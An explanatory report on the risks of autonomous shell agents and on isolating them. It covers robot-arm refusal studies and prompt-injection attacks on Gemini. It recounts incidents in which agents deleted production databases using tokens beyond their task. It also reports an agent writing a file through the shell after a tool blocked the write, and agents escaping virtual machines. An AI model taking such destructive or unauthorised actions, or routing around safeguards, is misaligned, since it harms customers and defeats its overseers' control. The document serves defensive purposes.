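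Nassi and colleagues reported the attacks to Google in February 2025. Google responded by adding more confirmations for sensitive actions, stricter handling of web links and better detection of injected instructions. Google called the techniques "theoretical" in its statement, although the researchers had filmed them. In August, Android Authority (2025) reported that Google had fixed the specific flaws. The researchers estimated that suitable defences would reduce the risks to between very low and medium.

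Google could deploy these defences to every Gemini user. OpenClaw runs commands without approval by default, so an owner who connects a hub has to set up equivalent confirmations themselves.

### Robot arms

Many tests with robots measure only whether a model refuses to do harm on request. In *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms*, Sun, Leet and colleagues (2026) tested seven leading models on RoboHarm, a set of harmful instructions for a two-armed robot. The models refused 73% of the requests in text, but only 18–25% when they controlled a simulated robot.

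The results on a physical robot were similar. Six models that directed the position of the robot's hands refused 18% of 612 trials, and three that controlled the individual joints refused 41% of 252. GPT-5.6 Sol refused every request in text but none on the real robot. In some transcripts the model missed the hazard, and in others it recognised the hazard and went ahead. Refusals often depended on whether the model was unsure what an object was, rather than on the harm the action would do.

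An earlier round of 300 trials on real robot arms had an even lower refusal rate. *AI robot arms were told to stab, burn and poison* (Popular AI, 2026) reports 22 explicit refusals, 20 of them from one model refusing one task.

A request to stab someone could reach a robot through an injected email or from a stranger using an exposed control panel, even though few owners would make one. These results suggest that the model's tendency to refuse such requests would offer little protection.

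Sun and Zhang (2026), in *When Coding Agents Get Arms*, studied a setup closer to a home shell agent. They connected OpenAI's Codex, with access to a shell and files, to a robot arm and gave it 36 tasks, mostly in simulation. Some were ordinary requests in a dangerous setting, such as switching on a cooker with an empty pot on it or powering a soldering iron lying on a wooden desk. Others were openly malicious, and the rest hid an attacker's instructions in something the agent had to read.

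Depending on the model and its settings, 72% to 94% of the tasks ended in an unsafe outcome. No model refused or asked for confirmation, so the remaining tasks were failed attempts. The more capable settings scored worse largely because they completed more of the tasks they started. The percentages imply that 12 to 17 of the 17 ordinary requests went wrong, as did 9 or 10 of the 11 with injected instructions. The sample is small, and the tasks were designed to be dangerous. For attacks on the arm's settings, Sun and Zhang counted a changed file as a successful attack even if the arm never moved.

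They also ran five tasks on a real arm, once each. In one, the arm rubbed a bare memory module with a wet tissue. In another, it spilled water over a module. The paper describes this second task in its text as carrying a cup along a path that passed over the module, but in a caption as pouring the liquid onto the circuit board. If the caption is right, the agent was told to pour the water, so the damage is much weaker evidence of a careless mistake.

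One simulated task involved a physical action that could harm a computer. An injected email asked the agent to have the arm press Enter on a keyboard while the screen showed a request to install malicious software. A robot that can reach its owner's keyboard could approve an action that the software reserves for a person.

Collisions are a more ordinary problem. *Coding Agents with Harness for Safe Robot Control* (2026) tested a coding agent on harmless tasks with an obstacle to avoid. The agent completed the tasks but hit the obstacle in most cases.

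### How few cases show real harm

Outside such tests, there seems to be no well-documented public case of an autonomous shell agent injuring someone, starting a fire or damaging a home. The OECD's *OpenClaw AI Agent Causes Data Loss and Faces Major Security Breach* (2026), an entry in an AI incident database, lists deleted emails and files and hijacked agents, but no physical damage.

Robots have hurt people, but for reasons other than an agent's shell access. Infobae's *Cinco casos en los que un robot atacó a un humano* (2026) describes a 35-kilogram humanoid robot in China that turned towards the audience during a dance routine and hit a child in the face. The article attributes most such incidents to software or calibration faults, and doesn't connect any of its five cases to an agent with shell access.

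The closest home example is an unverified anecdote in *OpenClaw + Home Assistant* (2026). The writer was leaving the house and asked the agent to check things. The agent asked whether it should close a window, but reported that it had already turned off the air conditioning because the writer had forgotten to do so the last time. The writer was pleased, but the same action could endanger a dog left at home in July.

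The lack of cases is somewhat reassuring, but few people have yet given an agent control of anything dangerous, and nobody seems to know how many. People are also more likely to post on social media about a deleted inbox than about a room that was too warm for an afternoon. The evidence justifies precautions with heaters and locks, but we can't use it to estimate how often they will be needed.

### Why physical mistakes are different

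An owner with a good backup can restore files after an agent's mistake, but a backup can't undo a flooded floor or a burned hand. *Towards the Harness of Embodied Agents* (2026) points out that no sandbox contains a physical action, so any check has to happen before the movement. *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety* (Jing, Hu and colleagues, 2026) similarly describes the failures of agents with bodies as "often costlier and less reversible".

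The agent may also have no way to notice the mistake. A command that switches on a heater's control pin succeeds whether the heater is warming a room or lying under a blanket. The agent learns about the blanket only if it has a suitable sensor and checks it.

An owner who runs an agent chooses to risk their own disk, but the agent's physical actions can also harm a child, a guest or the downstairs neighbour, who had no part in that decision and may not even know there is an agent in the building.

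### Safeguards the agent can't change

The most dependable safeguards are physical parts that work the same way whatever the agent does. A thermal cut-out is a switch that breaks the circuit when it gets too hot. Some reset themselves as they cool, while a thermal fuse works once and then needs replacing. A mechanical stop, which can be as simple as a bolt in the path of a moving arm, prevents movement beyond a certain point. A pump that draws from a ten-litre tank can't spill more than ten litres.

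Limiting the current to a motor limits how hard it can push. An ordinary fuse protects the wiring from an overload, but it will not stop an agent from leaving a heater on all night, because a heater drawing its normal current does not blow the fuse.

A manual switch should cut the power directly. If the switch only sends a signal to the Pi, it depends on the computer that may have failed. A switch also needs someone nearby to use it. Infobae reports that when a factory robot pinned a Tesla engineer in Texas, another worker had to press the emergency stop.

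A separate controller between the agent and the equipment can also reject values outside a safe range. *Towards the Harness of Embodied Agents* describes Thea, software that runs between a language model and a mobile robot. Thea takes a fresh sensor reading before each move and shortens any movement that would go too far. The model can't bypass this check. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) describes a stricter approach in which a program tests commands against formal safety rules.

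It also matters where the limits are stored, because the agent may be able to change them. In one of Sun and Zhang's tasks, an injected email led the agent to edit a configuration file and cut a joint's permitted rotation from 320 degrees to 40. That only made the arm less useful, but an agent with access to such a file could presumably also raise a speed limit. The limits are safer on a small separate controller, provided the agent can't replace the controller's program. Many hobby boards accept a new program over the same USB cable that carries their commands.

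Switching a device off isn't always the safe response to a failure. A heater should normally turn off when something fails, but the heating in an empty house in January should stay on enough to keep the pipes from freezing. If the agent fails, a door lock should keep burglars out but still let the people inside leave without the agent's help.

### A heater on a relay

Suppose an owner uses an agent to keep a reptile's tank at about 30°C. A 100-watt heater is connected through a relay to a Pi, in a room at 20°C. The tank loses 2 watts for every degree by which it is warmer than the room. If the heater stays on, the temperature $T$ stops rising when the tank loses heat as fast as the heater supplies it:

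$$2(T-20)=100,\qquad T=70.$$

If warming the tank by one degree takes 20,000 joules, the temperature $t$ seconds after the heater comes on, starting from 30°C, is

$$T(t)=70-40e^{-t/10{,}000}.$$

Dividing the 20,000 joules by the 2 watts gives the 10,000. These figures are invented but plausible, and the calculation assumes the whole tank is equally warm, although the area beside the heater would be hotter.

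The agent switches the relay on and plans to switch it off ten minutes later, when the tank will be at about 32°C. If the internet connection fails before then, the agent can't contact its language model, and the pin stays on. The tank passes 40°C after 48 minutes and 60°C after nearly four hours, and the animal probably dies long before then.

The owner could instead wire a mechanical thermostat into the heater's power line, after the relay, and set it to open at 35°C. Current then flows only when both the relay and the thermostat are closed.

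| What happens | Relay only | Relay and independent thermostat |
|---|---|---|
| Agent switches off after ten minutes | About 32°C | About 32°C |
| Agent stops working with the relay on | Rises towards 70°C | Stays near 35°C |
| An injected instruction sets the target to 60°C | Reaches 60°C | Stays near 35°C |
| The relay's contacts stick together | Rises towards 70°C | Stays near 35°C |
| Agent leaves the relay off | Falls towards 20°C | Falls towards 20°C |
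| Relay and thermostat both stick closed | Not applicable | Rises towards 70°C |

The thermostat doesn't make the agent any more reliable, and 35°C may still be too warm for some animals. The thermostat also has to be inside the tank, or it won't open in time. A thermal fuse in the same line would cut the power in the unlikely case that the relay and the thermostat both stick.

The thermostat can't help if the agent leaves the heater off, so the owner needs a second, small heater that bypasses the relay and has its own thermostat. Keeping the tank at 24°C takes only 8 watts. If a 15-watt heater's thermostat stuck closed, that heater alone could warm the tank to no more than 27.5°C.

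A smaller heater would be a cheaper improvement. By the same arithmetic, holding the tank at 30°C takes 20 watts, so the 100-watt heater is much larger than it needs to be. A 30-watt heater would warm the tank more slowly, but in a 20°C room it couldn't heat the tank past 35°C even if it stayed on. In a 30°C room in summer, the tank could reach 45°C, so the owner would still need the thermostat. Before relying on the smaller heater, the owner can take the animal out, leave the relay on for a day and use a separate thermometer to check the temperature at which the tank settles.

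## Why agents should be kept away from production systems

An agent that damages a production system can harm customers who don't know the agent exists. In April 2026, an agent working on a test system deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company whose software runs car-rental businesses. Nobody had asked the agent to change the live system, and the company hadn't knowingly given it access.

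### Nine seconds at PocketOS

PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, described the deletion in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, which he posted on X the next day. The company kept its data on a volume, roughly a rented virtual disk, with the hosting provider Railway. It also had a staging environment for testing changes before customers see them.

Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* dates the deletion to Friday 24 April. A coding agent was doing a routine job in staging, using Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in the programming tool Cursor. According to Crane, the agent found a credential that didn't match and tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume.

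The agent needed a Railway token to do that, and it found one in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, and he says he did not know it could also delete storage.

The agent then sent one request to Railway's API, the interface other programs use to give Railway instructions. The request contained the token, the instruction `volumeDelete` and the ID of a volume, which turned out to hold the production database. Railway's system accepted the token and deleted the volume without asking for confirmation. Crane says this took nine seconds.

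Deleting the volume also deleted its backups. Crane quotes Railway's documented warning that wiping a volume deletes all its backups. The newest copy he could restore was three months old.

On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect cars from rental companies that had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping his customers reconstruct reservations from payment histories, calendars and emails. Some newer customers were missing from the restored database, though the payment company Stripe was still billing them.

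### What Railway recovered and changed

Published accounts differ on the outcome. Techzine reported that PocketOS could not fully recover the last few months of data. A month after the deletion, *Agent-Inflicted Damage* (Halamish and Tokarev, 2026) still described some recent data as permanently lost.

Railway's account of the recovery is more reliable. Mahmoud Abdelwahab writes in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that Railway recovered the database and that the customer was back "with all their data". Crane had already announced the recovery on 27 April, in a post quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026). The more pessimistic accounts probably follow his first post, which he wrote before Railway could tell him whether recovery was possible.

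Railway keeps "disaster backups" at another site in case of hardware failure or a lost data centre, even for customers who haven't set up backups. PocketOS was lucky to benefit from them. Eleven days before the deletion at PocketOS, another customer had asked for help with a deleted volume in a forum thread titled *Postgress volume lost* (2026). A Railway employee replied that deletion through the API was immediate and permanent, and that the 48-hour recovery window covered only deletions made in the dashboard, Railway's control page for people.

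After the PocketOS incident, Railway extended the 48-hour delay to the API and began delaying the deletion of backups. It also promised clearer screens for creating tokens.

Crane and Railway disagree about those tokens. Crane complained that every Railway token was effectively root. Abdelwahab says customers could already limit a token to one project, or to one environment within it, but that this token covered the whole account. He concedes that Railway didn't make the choice obvious. A token limited to staging should not have worked on the production volume. But the limits he describes for ordinary tokens restrict where they work, not which operations they allow, so Crane may well have had no way to create one that could only manage domains.

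### What rests on the founder's word

Railway confirmed in its post that the agent found a token on the user's machine and used it to delete a production volume. Most of the other details come from Crane, including the staging task, the mismatched credential, the token's original purpose and the nine seconds. Crane was angry at Cursor and Railway and had contacted lawyers, while Railway was promoting its own tools for agents. Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic. Still, the core of the story is fairly reliable because Crane and Railway agree about the deletion itself, even though they dispute who is to blame.

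The agent's "confession" deserves less trust. When Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the volume, it listed the rules it had broken and wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. Crane treats this as an admission "on the record". In ITPro's *Nine seconds was all it took*, Darren Guccione, head of the password-security company Keeper Security, calls the explanation revealing.

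But the model wrote this text afterwards, in answer to a question that already implied it was at fault. A language model can produce a plausible explanation whether or not it matches what led to the earlier command. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) warns generally that models fill gaps in their knowledge with plausible-sounding answers. So the popular version, in which the agent mistook a live volume for a test one, is a reasonable guess with little evidence to support it.

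The quoted rules are better evidence. Crane says they match Cursor's documented instructions and his own project's rules. If so, the agent had written instructions against destructive actions and carried one out anyway.

### Why a separate network would not have saved the database

Even on a Raspberry Pi in its own network segment, PocketOS's agent could have deleted the database if the same token had been in a file on the Pi. The request went over the internet to Railway, which accepted it because the token was valid. A token can therefore give an agent access to a production system even when no cable or private network connects the agent's device to it.

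An outbound rule that blocked Railway's address would have stopped the request, but it would probably also have stopped the agent from working on staging, assuming PocketOS kept that on Railway too. Requests about staging and production go to the same address, and encryption hides the volume's identifier from an ordinary firewall. Railway's own permission check is the natural place to tell the two apart, but this token's permissions allowed the request.

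A dedicated device could also have helped because a new computer doesn't contain forgotten tokens like those on a developer's everyday machine. But copying over the old project folder, including its settings files, could bring such tokens with it.

The deletion was also so fast that supervision was nearly useless. Crane contacted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes, but the volume had been gone for most of that time. A person watching the screen would have had seconds to notice the request, work out which volume the identifier referred to and stop the agent.

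Even a slower deletion leaves little time to intervene. TechRadar's *Rogue AI agent reportedly deletes full season of Swedish TV show* mentions another case, in which Claude Code deleted nearly 50,000 files in 103 seconds. At a steady rate, a developer who took 30 seconds to react would have lost about 14,000 of them. Companies often take far longer to detect an insider incident, meaning harm by a person or program with legitimate access. The 600 security chiefs surveyed by the security company Trellix put the time at about seven hours, according to Help Net Security's *Most companies count AI agents as insiders* (2026).

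Deleting the volume also left PocketOS unable to restore its backups itself. Railway's *Backups* lists daily copies kept for six days, weekly copies kept for 27 and monthly copies kept for 89. Such copies help after a bad software update, but by Crane's account, even a full set would have been deleted with the volume. Abdelwahab gives a slightly different account, saying the deletion made the backups "look unavailable" in the dashboard. A company needs at least one copy in a separate account, with credentials that aren't stored anywhere the agent can read.

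### Replit, a television season and Amazon

Replit, whose agent builds software for its users, had a similar accident in July 2025. According to PC Gamer's *I destroyed months of your work in seconds, says AI coding tool*, the agent deleted a developer's entire database during a code freeze, a period when nobody is supposed to change the software. The agent could evidently still change the database despite the freeze. Replit's chief executive apologised. The agent said it had "panicked", but that is no better as evidence than the PocketOS confession.

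A more recent story is much less certain. In October 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* repeated a report from the Swedish newspaper Aftonbladet about the reality competition *The Challenge Sverige*. Aftonbladet's unnamed sources said that the production company, Mastiff, gave an AI agent access to its production server and that the agent deleted the finished season.

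The broadcaster, TV4, disputes this. The Insider's *ИИ-агент удалил смонтированный сезон шведского реалити-шоу The Challenge* follows its statements over the day. TV4 first said it knew nothing about an AI agent. Its programme director then said the cause was not an AI agent "acting independently", which didn't rule out an agent under someone's direction. Finally, the channel said its investigation had found human error at Mastiff, "not AI". TV4 hasn't published the investigation, and Aftonbladet hasn't named its sources, so the case shouldn't count as a confirmed agent failure.

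TV4 does confirm that the edit is gone and that Mastiff's backup failed. The raw footage survived, but Mastiff has to edit the whole season again, and the premiere has moved from 22 November to some time in 2027. With a reliable backup, Mastiff could have restored the edit, and the argument about AI would have had little practical importance.

Halamish and Tokarev cite a report that Kiro, a coding agent from Amazon's cloud business, tried to "delete and recreate" part of a production environment while troubleshooting, which took down a cost-analysis service for about 13 hours. In the scornful opinion piece *AWS suffered at least two outages caused by AI tools*, England objects to Amazon blaming the engineer. An engineer may well have granted too much access, but such access also allows an agent to delete something it shouldn't.

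### What Cyera counted

Halamish and Tokarev, who work for the data-security software company Cyera, report 188 cases in which autonomous AI systems harmed organisations without an outside attacker.

The researchers gathered 7,246 public records from September 2023 to May 2026, including incident database entries, news reports, research and developer posts. They used Claude Opus 4.7 to clean the records, select relevant cases and group them, then reviewed the results by hand. That left 344 cases, of which 188 involved no attacker.

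The report's figures are hard to reconcile. Elsewhere, it describes the 188 as cases that involved corporate production environments, which isn't the same thing. The three published categories total 218 incidents (59, 22 and 137), and the report doesn't explain how they relate to either 188 or 344. Many of the cases, such as stranded robotaxis and a customer-service chatbot that exposed records, have nothing to do with a shell. The report's mistake about PocketOS also suggests that the review missed at least one outdated claim.

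Cyera has a commercial reason to make the problem look large, since *The Helpful Agent Problem Part III* (2026) belongs to a series tied to the launch of its product Agent Guardian. But companies have good reasons to hide such accidents, as Halamish and Tokarev note, so the true total could also be higher.

Another vendor, Manifold Security, lists only 59 incidents between July 2025 and September 2026, according to IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* (2026). Fewer than a quarter came with a full explanation of the cause. These counts show that agents have repeatedly damaged live systems, but nobody can calculate an incident rate from them without knowing how many agents ran safely over the same period.

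### The advice of six cyber agencies

On 1 May 2026, a week after the PocketOS deletion, the Australian Signals Directorate published its guidance jointly with two American agencies, CISA and the NSA, and the national cyber security centres of Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The guidance is for governments, operators of critical infrastructure and industry. It divides the risks of agents into five groups and gives an invented example of each. The right-hand column below applies these groups to PocketOS.

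| Risk | The agencies' example | At PocketOS |
|---|---|---|
| Privilege | A purchasing agent has broad access to finance and email, and an attacker who takes over one of its minor tools inherits all of it | A token for managing domains could delete databases |
| Design and configuration | A support agent keeps relying on permissions that the system checked only at startup | The API deleted immediately, though the dashboard waited 48 hours |
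| Behaviour | An agent installing updates also deletes firewall logs because a malicious insider asked it to | The agent deleted a volume that nobody had asked it to delete |
| Structural | One agent's false output misleads others until several systems fail | Deleting one volume also put its backups out of reach |
| Accountability | Several agents handle a payment, and nobody can tell which one caused the error | The agent's reasons remain unknown, and the companies dispute the blame |

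The agencies advise organisations never to give agents "broad or unrestricted access", especially to sensitive data or critical systems, and to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. An agent should have the least access its task requires, and its credentials should expire when the task ends. Agents shouldn't be able to raise their own privileges or write to the logs that record their actions.

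The agencies want a person to approve each action before the agent takes it if a mistake could do serious harm, such as deleting critical records or resetting a system. System designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval. The agencies also suggest asking whether a repetitive process needs an agent, since dropping a pointless process may be safer than automating it.

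The guidance gives little evidence of how well each measure works, and some have known weaknesses. It recommends "do-not-do" rules, which PocketOS apparently had. Human approval is stronger in principle, but most testers in Anthropic's experiment failed to reject a clearly dangerous command. The advice to limit access is better because limits still work when the model ignores its instructions and the reviewer is tired.

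### The case for working near live systems

Taken literally, "low-risk tasks only" rules out some of the work companies most want help with. If a booking site fails at three in the morning under real traffic while the staging copy works, an agent confined to staging has nothing to investigate. Halamish and Tokarev, who describe dozens of deletions, still say that useful agents must connect to the systems employees use every day, "including the most sensitive ones". Britain's National Cyber Security Centre also expects significant benefits from agents, though mainly for repetitive, well-understood and low-risk work, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use*.

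Keeping agents out of production doesn't remove the risk of a mistaken deletion, because people break production systems too. In Trellix's survey, companies attributed an average of 43% of insider incidents to careless or accidental actions by people and 28% to AI systems. These figures don't show that agents are safer, because people presumably still do most of the work.

In Guccione's view, PocketOS suffered an access-control failure. A tired employee or a faulty script with the same token could have deleted the same volume, and the remedy would be much the same.

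Agents make loose access more dangerous than it used to be. Abdelwahab points out that Railway's API treated the agent's request like one from an automated deployment job. Such a job normally runs the same instructions every time, and if its credential fails, it stops with an error instead of searching other files for a better one. If only scripts had been running there, PocketOS's overpowered token might have sat on that disk for years without causing trouble.

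### Access in stages

Companies can get much of the benefit of agents without letting them change live data freely. In a survey of 418 IT and security professionals, 53% said their organisations already let agents act alone on low-risk tasks but required human review for riskier ones, according to The Paypers' *CSA survey finds that 82% of enterprises have unknown AI agents*. Only 11% automatically blocked an agent that exceeded its permitted scope. Token Security commissioned the survey and has an interest in the gap between those figures.

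For most development work, the agent needs only a recent copy of the data, in an account with no production credentials. If the agent destroys the copy, someone can make another. Restoring the copy from a backup also shows that the backup works. The company should replace customers' names and payment details before giving the agent access, because leaking them from the copy would do as much harm as leaking them from the original.

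An agent investigating an outage needs live information, but it can usually start with permission only to read logs and measurements. The database must enforce that limit. Read-only access still allows leaks, and a badly written query can slow the site for everyone. Running queries on a replica, a second database that continuously copies the first, avoids the slowdown. The replica doesn't replace a backup, because it copies deletions too.

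Once the agent has found a likely cause, it can propose a change for a person to review, and a separate program can then apply it with credentials the agent never sees. Railway's dashboard has a similar review step, which collects changes and shows what will be different before anyone deploys them. This safeguard can fail if the agent is able to bypass it, as happened at PocketOS, where the agent used a token to call the API directly, without any review.

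The reviewer also needs to know what the change will affect. A request to delete volume `3d2c42fb` looks harmless to someone who assumes it belongs to staging. Showing the volume's name, environment and last booking time would make the danger obvious. Crane suggests requiring the user to type the volume's name, but an agent can do that as easily as a person. His other suggestions include approval by email or text message, which works only if the agent can't read the owner's inbox or messages.

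Some urgent fixes can't wait until a reviewer is awake. For those, a company might let the agent restart one service or restore the software's previous version, using a token that permits nothing else and expires within an hour. Both actions are normally easy to reverse, though restoring an old version can cause problems if the database has changed since.

Permanent deletion should be the last step, after a delay that gives people time to notice a mistake. Railway's 48-hour delay would have been plenty for PocketOS, whose customers were affected almost at once. But PocketOS lost its volume on a Friday afternoon, so the delay would have ended on Sunday afternoon, and a company that lost a rarely used archive at the same time might not have noticed until Monday. A week would be safer, and storing a deleted volume for a few more days costs little.

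A delay on deleting volumes also doesn't protect against an agent that deletes data inside the database. In another Railway forum thread, *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, a children's education business asked for the same kind of rescue as PocketOS. The command in the title removes a group of tables and everything that depends on them but leaves the volume in place. Someone replied that the two situations were "very different" because Railway's safeguards covered deletion of the volume itself. An agent with permission to change tables can therefore still destroy the data immediately, and the company's own separate backup may be the only way to recover it.

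## How to isolate the device, and how well isolation holds

Token limits and deletion delays depend on the service that stores the data. The owner has to arrange the rest of the protection by deciding where the agent runs, which machines it can contact, and how to stop it and start again. None of this is especially hard, but a mistake can go unnoticed for months, as Anthropic found in July 2026.

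### What each method shares with its host

| Where the agent runs | What it shares | What a failure exposes | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate account on an everyday computer | The kernel, installed programs, network connection and hardware | Everything on the computer, if a flaw gives the agent root | Free, with a few minutes of setup |
| Container | The host's kernel and hardware, plus any folder the owner connects | The host, through a kernel flaw; a connected folder, without any flaw | Free software and little memory |
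| Virtual machine | The host's hardware and the software that simulates a computer, plus any connected folder | The host, through a flaw in that software; a connected folder, without any flaw | Memory and disk space, and a slower start |
| Cloud machine | A provider's server, usually with other customers | Whatever its cloud account and private network allow | A bill for as long as it exists |
| Dedicated device | Only the local network | Other devices on that network | The device, its electricity and its upkeep |

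A separate account on an everyday computer gives the least protection. Even without a security flaw to exploit, the agent can usually connect to services that only accept connections from that computer, such as a developer's test database with no password.

A cloud machine takes the agent off the home network, and the owner can replace the machine within minutes. But the owner can't physically unplug it, and most of the exposed OpenClaw panels in SecurityScorecard's data were on rented servers.

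Speed is rarely a good reason to choose a weaker isolation method. A full virtual machine often takes tens of seconds to start, according to *Fault-Tolerant Sandboxing for AI Coding Agents* (Yan, 2025). That delay is a nuisance if the agent needs a new machine for every command, but an agent that keeps the same machine all week waits only once. NVIDIA adds that the overhead of virtualization is often small compared with the time spent on calls to the language model.

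All five methods leave the agent's credentials as powerful as before.

### Advice from the NCSC, IMDA and NVIDIA

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published interim advice on 20 August 2026, after several incidents in which AI systems did things nobody had authorised. According to Turner, in *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security*, the NCSC ranks network restrictions on a four-level scale, from unrestricted access to no external network and a locally hosted model. A similar scale for computing goes from sharing a machine with other work, without isolation, to running on dedicated hardware.

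The NCSC wants organisations to decide how much autonomy a job needs before they choose their controls. It also suggests running early experiments during office hours, when people are around to intervene, and allowing night and weekend work only once the controls have been shown to work. Many OpenClaw owners let their agents work overnight from the start, since that is part of the appeal.

Accounts of the NCSC's advice differ on when to sandbox agents. Professional Security's *NCSC, comments on agentic AI* and Turner both report that organisations should always run agents in a sandbox, while *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* (Mascellino, 2026) links the recommendation to higher-risk deployments.

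Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a government regulator, advises against installing OpenClaw on a main work or personal device that contains sensitive data (*Responsible Deployment of OpenClaw*, 2026). Like Microsoft, IMDA recommends a separate machine, either a dedicated device or a cloud instance. It also advises against giving OpenClaw root access, and prefers several agents with narrow jobs to one with access to everything.

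NVIDIA's mandatory controls are limits on outgoing connections, a block on writing files outside the agent's working folder, and a block on changing the agent's configuration files. It recommends a virtual machine but doesn't require one, and it doesn't ask for a separate device.

Part of the difference comes from the threats each addresses. NVIDIA wrote for programmers and designed its mandatory controls against prompt injection. It explicitly excludes the risks of inaccurate model output, which it treats as the user's responsibility. An agent that follows all of NVIDIA's mandatory rules can therefore still delete the wrong files inside its working folder. OpenClaw owners have to worry about mistakes as well as attacks, so IMDA's advice is a better starting point for them.

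All three recommend credentials that give the agent only the access its task requires, as does the Australian Signals Directorate in the six-agency guidance.

### Whether a container or virtual machine is enough

Most of the accidents described so far didn't require the agent to escape from anything. If a container has access to one project folder, a mistaken deletion can destroy that folder and the container's own files, but the photos elsewhere on the computer are safe. The owner can discard the container and start another. This is much better than running the agent directly on a laptop, and a programmer who would never carry a second computer may well accept it.

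IMDA is more cautious, warning that a basic container or virtual machine may not provide enough isolation without further safeguards, because containers share the host's kernel and software can escape from them. That explanation doesn't fit a virtual machine, which runs its own kernel. IMDA also accepts a separate cloud instance, which is usually a virtual machine on somebody else's server. The advice makes more sense if the concern is that an agent that escapes on a laptop would find the owner's files, which it wouldn't find on a cloud provider's server.

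NVIDIA is similarly concerned that, because coding agents run arbitrary code by design, an attacker who controls one can directly target a flaw in a shared kernel. The NCSC warns that agents themselves might find weaknesses in their sandbox, and recommends several layers of isolation. In August 2026, Trail of Bits' *VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents* reported that a capable agent had escaped from virtual machines in tests.

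Escaping isolation takes deliberate effort, so an agent is unlikely to do it by accident during routine work. The danger is greater if an attacker is directing the agent, or if the model tries to get around the barrier to finish its task. Gemini CLI's model did something similar on a small scale when it wrote a file through the shell after the file tool had blocked the write.

Ready-made secure packages don't guarantee isolation. Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026) examined four OpenClaw-type agents in *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*. One was NemoClaw, NVIDIA's package for running OpenClaw in a secured environment, which IMDA mentions as a safer version. Several protections failed against attackers with modest abilities. In all four agents, the file access controls ran with the same privileges as the code that processed incoming text, so an attacker who took over that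 code could endanger the controls too.

Pirch and colleagues think well-established operating-system techniques could fix many of these problems, but they found that running such an agent securely currently takes detailed knowledge and careful configuration. This is an argument for separate hardware, at least for owners without that knowledge. One wrong setting can give a container access to the owner's whole home folder. A new Raspberry Pi has none of the owner's files on it, so a similar mistake there wouldn't expose them.

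On an everyday computer, a virtual machine is decent protection against accidents, but a single flaw in it could expose everything the owner has on that computer. On a dedicated device, it is a useful extra layer of protection. The agent can have root inside the virtual machine while the owner keeps root on the device, and resetting the virtual machine is quick. A Mac mini can run one comfortably, though a small Raspberry Pi may not have enough memory.

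### A layout for one agent

Suppose the household with 14 other devices puts its Raspberry Pi in a separate network segment. The router supports VLANs and firewall rules, and an old desktop in the main part of the network stores the logs. In the table, "allowed" means the source may start a connection. The firewall lets replies through, so the Pi can answer the owner's laptop but can't open a connection to it.

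| Source | Destination | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner's laptop | Pi, remote login only | Allowed | The owner has to maintain it |
| Log computer | Pi, remote login only | Allowed | It copies the logs as the Pi writes them |
| Other household devices | Pi | Refused | An infected TV shouldn't reach the agent's control panel |
| Pi | Router, for a network address and name lookups | Allowed | The Pi can't get online without them |
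| Pi | Router's settings page | Refused | The agent could change these rules |
| Pi | Every other segment, including the log computer | Refused | A mistake or takeover stays on the Pi |
| Pi | Model provider | Allowed | The agent needs its language model |
| Pi | Owner's chat service | Allowed | Requests and replies travel through it |
| Pi | Software update servers | Allowed | The Pi needs security fixes |
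| Pi | Company VPN and production systems | Refused | The agent has no work there |
| Pi | Any other internet address | Refused | This limits leaks and attacks on strangers |
| Internet | Pi | Refused | The control panel stays private |

Many firewalls apply the first rule that matches, so rules that allow specific traffic have to come before rules that block traffic generally. The Pi should also be alone in its network segment, because devices in the same segment can normally contact each other without going through the router's firewall.

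The log computer opens the connection, so the Pi never needs permission to contact it. It logs in to an account on the Pi that can only read logs and copies new entries as they appear. An agent with root could still write false entries or stop the logging, but it couldn't change what the log computer had already copied. If new entries suddenly stop, that is a warning sign.

The Pi also shouldn't hold any production credentials, because the firewall can't protect a production system that shares an address with a permitted service.

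The owner should be able to cut the power by hand, without relying on anything the agent controls. This rules out a smart plug that the agent can operate through the household's hub. If the dedicated device is an old laptop, unplugging it isn't enough either, because it will keep running on its battery.

### Why the rules belong on the router

The owner could write most of these rules in the Pi's own firewall, but an agent with root could delete them. To remove a rule on the router, it would need the router's password or a flaw in the router's software.

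IMDA applies the same principle to every important safeguard. It wants the off switch, outbound rules and logging to sit in a separate system that the agent cannot access or modify. It concludes that an agent able to disable these "is not contained".

A few oversights can undo the isolation. The router's password might be in a note on the Pi or in a browser profile the owner copied over. The Pi might also have the household's main Wi-Fi password saved from setup, and an agent with root could then join that network. Reinstalling the Pi's operating system and connecting it by cable to a port assigned to its segment avoids this. Many routers also keep separate rules for IPv4 and IPv6, the older and newer kinds of internet address, so blocking traffic on one may not block it on the other.

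Not every household router supports VLANs, but many offer a guest network, which usually keeps visitors' devices off the main network. This is a reasonable substitute, though it rarely limits which internet addresses the Pi can contact. It may also prevent the owner's laptop from logging in to the Pi unless the laptop joins the guest network too.

### When the agent needs more of the web

A short list of permitted services suits an agent that answers messages and works on a few files, but not one that has to compare prices at 200 shops. Simple firewall lists also rely on IP addresses, which large services change often and share with unrelated sites.

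A proxy is a program that makes connections on the agent's behalf. When the agent requests a page, the proxy checks the request against the owner's rules and, if they permit it, fetches the page and passes it back. It can also refuse uploads, limit requests per minute and log each one. The proxy must run on another machine, and the router must block the Pi's direct connections, or the agent can bypass it.

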